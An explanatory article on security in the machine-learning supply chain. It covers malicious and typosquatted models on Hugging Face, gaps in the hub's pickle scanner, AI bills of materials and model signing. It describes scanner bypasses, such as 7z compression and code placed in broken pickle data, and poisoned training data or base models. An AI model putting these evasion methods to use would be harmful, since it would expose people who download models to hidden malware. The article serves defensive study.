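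Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes for the upload in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believed that someone had almost certainly inflated these figures, so they are a poor guide to the number of victims. They still helped put the fake among the hub's top trending uploads, where more people would see it. Choosing a safe model format would not have protected anyone who ran the script, because the attack was not in the model file.

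### What Hugging Face checks in a file

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and labels pickle files by the functions they name. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) described a red label for functions that attackers often use and yellow, orange or grey labels for less worrying ones. The labels don't show what the code would do. One file opened a back door into the user's computer, but Hugging Face reported only that it used `exec`, a function that runs any Python code.

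Casey and colleagues collected information on 555,755 models in March 2024 and examined the 4,023 most downloaded. These contained 22,834 model files, of which 41% used safetensors and 59% used formats the researchers considered unsafe. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 38% of the files in unsafe formats.

| Format | Files | Not flagged by Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8,058 | 3,160 |
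| NumPy | 2,357 | 2,357 |
| ONNX | 1,919 | 1,919 |
| H5 | 581 | 581 |
| Plain pickle | 539 | 301 |
| Joblib | 7 | 7 |
| TorchScript | 5 | 4 |

Casey and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the scanner's focus on pickle. That explains the gap for NumPy, ONNX and H5 files, but the scanner also did not flag about 40% of the PyTorch and plain pickle files. Users got no warning about the format of unflagged files, though these files were not necessarily malicious.

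To test whether an attacker could exploit these formats, the researchers added harmless code to 10,528 of the files and loaded them. The method worked on 96% of the files. This shows that an attacker could tamper with such files, but not that anyone had. The 96% figure also combines formats that are not equally dangerous, because only ONNX and TorchScript require the victim to run the hidden instructions as a separate step.

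The researchers gave a 98% confidence level for their sample, but that calculation assumes random sampling, and they had picked the most popular models. Their results describe what people were downloading in early 2024 better than they describe the hub as a whole.

Actual malware was rare. Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in isolation, recorded what each one did and found 14 malicious files, or roughly one in 900. Nine opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer, which Salvati's limits on outgoing connections could stop. The other five did things like open a web browser or print "pwnd!", and looked like experiments.

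In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious PyTorch models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their maker had compressed them with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, which kept the scanner from reading them properly. The pickle data inside was also broken, but the harmful code came early enough to run before loading failed.

Hugging Face's scanner still missed files in 2026. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tested a detector that monitors how models behave when they run. It lists at least eight detected uploads from a single account, with names such as "pickle-scanner-bypass-smtplib-smtp". Hugging Face's scanner had flagged none of the eight. The detector found them a day after they were uploaded, before anyone had downloaded them, and Hugging Face had removed them by September. The scanner had also missed another upload, whose name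 ended in "poc" (proof of concept), for 19 days. That file had no downloads when the detector found it, and it was still online in September.

Someone looking for victims would be unlikely to mention a scanner bypass in the file's name. These uploads fit Wood's guess in 2024 that many of the malicious files on Hugging Face came from bounty hunters and professional testers. Counts of malicious uploads therefore overstate the number of criminals. The missed detections still matter because a criminal could use the same methods under a believable name, perhaps that of the victim's employer.

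Hugging Face also leaves some models unscanned. *DITTO* (2026) used such models, and others that Hugging Face had labelled "Unsafe", in a test collection of 1,051 pickle models, 92 of them malicious. An engineer who sees no warning beside a model should check whether Hugging Face scanned it.

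## Bills of materials and the origin of models

When researchers disclosed the Log4j flaw in 2021, companies had to work out which of their Java programs contained the library. A software bill of materials (SBOM) makes that search quick. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which a security team can automatically match against a database of known flaws.

An SBOM for the insurer's letter-sorting system would list the code libraries but might leave out the model and its training data. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft describes this gap in a 2026 guide for the software industry group SAFECode. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM or ML-BOM) also lists models, datasets and their origins. In early 2024 the US Army asked companies how to automate such lists. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the Army wanted the lists to cover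 the components needed to build, train, validate and configure a model.

A model card covers some of the same ground, but the model's makers write it for human readers.

| | SBOM | AI bill of materials | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Usually the software's maker, using an automated tool | The model's maker or a company that uses the model | The model's makers |
| Format | Structured and machine-readable | The same, with extra fields for models and data | Mostly prose, with no standard content |
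| Main use | Finding software with a known flaw | Finding models and data with a known problem | Deciding whether a model suits a job |

### An entry for the insurer's model

The insurer's entry for its fine-tuned model might look like this (all the details are fictional).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | letter-sorter |
| Version | 1.2 |
| File hash | 4b1e…c07a |
| Base model | openletter-base 2.0, file hash 91d3…5f2e |
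| Datasets | Customer letters 2025; public-complaints 1.1 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the base model; internal use only for letter-sorter |
| File format | safetensors |

A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte produces a different hash, so a hash identifies a file more reliably than its name does.

Suppose someone replaced openletter-base 2.0 with a malicious copy for nine days, and a security company publishes the copy's hash. The insurer searches its bill of materials for that hash. If the hash appears in the base model field, letter-sorter was built from the malicious copy. If the field has the same name but a different hash, the engineers probably downloaded the genuine file.

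The base model field is essential because fine-tuning changes a model's numbers, which gives letter-sorter a different hash from its base. A search of the insurer's finished models alone would find nothing. The safetensors format doesn't rule out a compromise either, because malicious code in the base model may have run when the engineers first loaded it.

The entry cannot show that letter-sorter is safe, because it would look the same if a stranger had planted misleading examples in public-complaints 1.1 and nobody had noticed. A search that finds no match means only that nobody has reported a problem with anything on the list, and the list may be incomplete or wrong.

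### What the podcast's guests said

In the season 2 clips from The MLSecOps Podcast, Dehghanpisheh asks the security specialist Sandy Dunn how important an AI bill of materials is. Dunn compares it to a nutrition label and calls such labels "critical resources" for leaders who need to know what a system contains. The buyer depends on the manufacturer to fill in the label truthfully, as with food.

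Omar Khawaja of Databricks told Diana Kelley that these records help a model's owner find out why it has suddenly started to misbehave. Without knowing which version of the data went into the model, the owner can't tell whether someone poisoned the data, the data was merely poor, or the new data had nothing to do with the problem. Chris Van Pelt, whose company sells software for keeping such records, wanted a manifest for each model that recorded its training data, its training code and the settings its makers chose.

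Brian Pendleton discussed SBOMs and model cards in the first part of a two-part interview on the MLSecOps Podcast, *AI Security: Map It, Manage It, Master It* (13 March 2025). The podcast's notes list "the benefits of using SBOMs over model cards for risk management" among the subjects, along with mapping every place where a company uses AI, but they don't give Pendleton's reasons for favouring SBOMs. The second part, *Rethinking AI Red Teaming* (19 March 2025), covered red teaming, zero trust and privacy. The notes don't name a host for either part.

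One possible reason, according to Ngo, is that model cards follow no common standard and often omit the software packages involved, so a security team can't reliably match them against known flaws. Model cards are also easy to copy, and the uploader of the fake OpenAI model copied one in 2026. A copied bill of materials would be a little harder to pass off if it listed a hash for every file, because the uploader's malicious script would not be on it, but the uploader could edit the list.

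The case for SBOMs is weaker if they cover only ordinary software, because a model card at least describes the model. A card can also state that the model's makers tested it only on short letters in English, which a list of components would not show. The insurer has a use for both documents because they deal with different risks.

Ron F. Del Rosario saw different risks in rented models and in-house ones. He told Dehghanpisheh in May 2024 that in-house models take more of a security lead's time, because the lead has to guide the developers through the whole process. He would ask how the team gathered its training data and who can access it. If the data came from customers, he would also check that the company had permission to use it. The MLSecOps Podcast's notes for the episode also mention provenance, controls, audit trails and a short security checklist that Del Rosario introduced at SAP.

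An audit trail is a dated record of who did what. The insurer's bill of materials shows that public-complaints 1.1 went into letter-sorter, while an audit trail could show which engineer added it and who approved the decision. For a rented model, the provider holds both records. Ngo acknowledges that a bill of materials for a closed model may contain little more than the vendor's name, the version and a file hash, and a customer who only sends requests to the model has no file to hash. Elsewhere in the guide, Ngo says bills of materials make components behind an API traceable, but this is true only if the provider discloses those components.

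### What buyers can ask for

A customer can try to get that disclosure through its contract. Charlie McCarthy interviewed Cari Miller about buying AI in *AI Governance Essentials*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast released on 7 November 2024. According to the episode notes, they discussed practical ways to ensure transparency and accountability, and a September 2024 White House memo on how federal agencies should buy AI. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that the White House told agencies in the memo to write contracts that reduce their dependence on a single vendor. The notes don't list what a supplier should disclose. They also don't mention bills of materials, though McCarthy or Miller may have raised them in the episode.

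Miller returned to the subject a year later with Gisele Waters, a co-founder of the AI Procurement Lab, on the podcast of NASPO, an association of US state procurement officials. The notes to NASPO's *AI for Government* list things for buyers to require, including model provenance, audit rights, incident reporting and a way to leave the vendor. A supplier could meet much of the provenance requirement by providing an AI bill of materials, and audit rights would let the buyer check whether it was accurate.

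McCarthy speaks in two of the season 2 clips and doesn't mention bills of materials in either. Protect AI's *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House dated 15 March, lists McCarthy as MLSecOps Director and one of two contacts. It calls for cryptographic signatures on models and more transparency in the supply chain, but doesn't mention bills of materials. The company's team signed the submission, so it is weak evidence of McCarthy's own views.

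The omission is odd because Protect AI had promoted the idea elsewhere. In testimony to a congressional hearing on securing AI, the company urged the government, its contractors and regulated industries to adopt a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM). Dehghanpisheh made a similar case to businesses in a conference talk, which the company describes in *Revolutionizing AI Security with an AI Bill of Materials (AI-BOM)*. Both accounts also advertise Radar, a Protect AI product that generates these lists.

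### Whether companies will keep the lists

An AI bill of materials is harder to produce than an SBOM, and many companies have never had a good inventory of even their ordinary software. Khawaja said that security teams had long treated this work as "nice to have" and rarely got to it, because patching, login security and detecting attacks came first. Protect AI told the congressional committee that no business or agency could list all its models, with the data they process and the people involved. These are impressions from people in the industry rather than survey findings, though Salvati had said much the same about software inventories.

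If few suppliers produce bills of materials and few customers read them, a new format will not help much. A list that nobody has updated for a year can even do harm, because a security team may take "no match" as good news.

Khawaja replied that AI turns such records from a convenience into a necessity, because nobody can explain a model's behaviour without knowing its data. Legal pressure may do more than this good reason to make companies keep them, since companies have ignored good reasons before. Ngo cites the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act as a law that requires organisations to track software components with SBOMs.

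The insurer also doesn't have to wait for its suppliers, because its engineers can record the name, source and hash of every model they download. A simple script could automate most of this. The engineers could then use the record to find a model that someone later reports as malicious. The insurer would still need its suppliers' help to learn what data a model was trained on, or which earlier model it came from.

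By 2026, the formats for bills of materials had developed further than their use in practice. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for SBOMs and now have fields for models and datasets, so different companies' tools can read the same list. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* explains how to declare a model and has a section on model cards, which suggests that the card and the bill of materials may end up in one document.

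Governments have issued more guidance on SBOMs in general than on the AI version. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance advising organisations to generate SBOMs at several points in a program's life. Agencies in many other countries endorsed it. Ngo applies the same advice to AI, so the insurer would make or update its list after preparing the letters, after training, at deployment and whenever it retrained the model. CISA has also had a working group on AI bills of materials. According to SC Media's *Building AI BOMs*, Helen Oakley of SAP co-led the group.

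Ngo describes several obstacles to producing AI bills of materials but gives no figure for how many organisations produce them. The tools for generating them are underdeveloped. Owners may withhold details of a dataset to protect patients' privacy or their own trade secrets. Companies also want different things from a bill of materials. A security team needs hashes and library versions, while a compliance team may care more about licences and the right to use the data.

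For a model from a public hub, Ngo suggests generating the list from the model card and configuration files. This is convenient, but the list repeats any errors in the card. A tool that did this for the fake OpenAI model would have reproduced the genuine model's description.

### What a signature proves

Anyone can type a false entry into a bill of materials, so a digital signature is firmer evidence of who released a file. After training a model, its maker runs a program that computes a hash of the files and signs the hash with a secret key. A user's program recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one byte has changed since the signing.

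The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first version of its model signing tool in April 2025. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group and works at OpenAI, described its progress on the OpenSSF podcast in July 2026. He recommends signing through Sigstore, a service that spares developers from guarding a long-term key, though companies can also use their existing keys. He said NVIDIA was already signing new models on its hub, and the foundation was working with the model hub Kaggle to sign models at upload and verify them on its servers. In future, he said, a library such as PyTorch might load only models that pass the check.

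That would stop someone from secretly altering a signed model on a hub or in the insurer's own storage. It would also help against impostors, if users check who signed. Maruseac mentioned several uploaders of Llama models on Hugging Face. One was Meta, which makes Llama, and the others were security researchers showing that a name alone is not enough. An impostor can produce a valid signature under another identity, so a program that accepts any valid signature would let the impostor's model through.

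A signature doesn't prove that the signer is honest or careful, so users still have to test how a model behaves. The insurer could validly sign a model built on a poisoned base model, and a maker could validly sign a pickle file that already contained malicious code. Maruseac recalled interns sabotaging one another's training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, from which training then restarted. Signing only the finished model would not reveal this, but signing each checkpoint could show where the files had changed.

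Signing a bill of materials makes later changes detectable, but it can't correct an entry that was false from the start. Ngo therefore goes too far in calling a signed and versioned bill of materials "tamper-proof".

OpenSSF wants the second version of its format to hold many signed statements about a model in one file. One might record that a developer made model B by compressing model A, and another might give a model's score on a test. A companion tool called GUAC could assemble an AI bill of materials from these statements, so nobody would have to piece it together from spreadsheets. If a dataset turned out to be bad, GUAC could also list every model trained on it. The design isn't settled. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, and Maruseac warned that someone could delete a line. If the missing line named a poisoned base model, the insurer's search would find no match.
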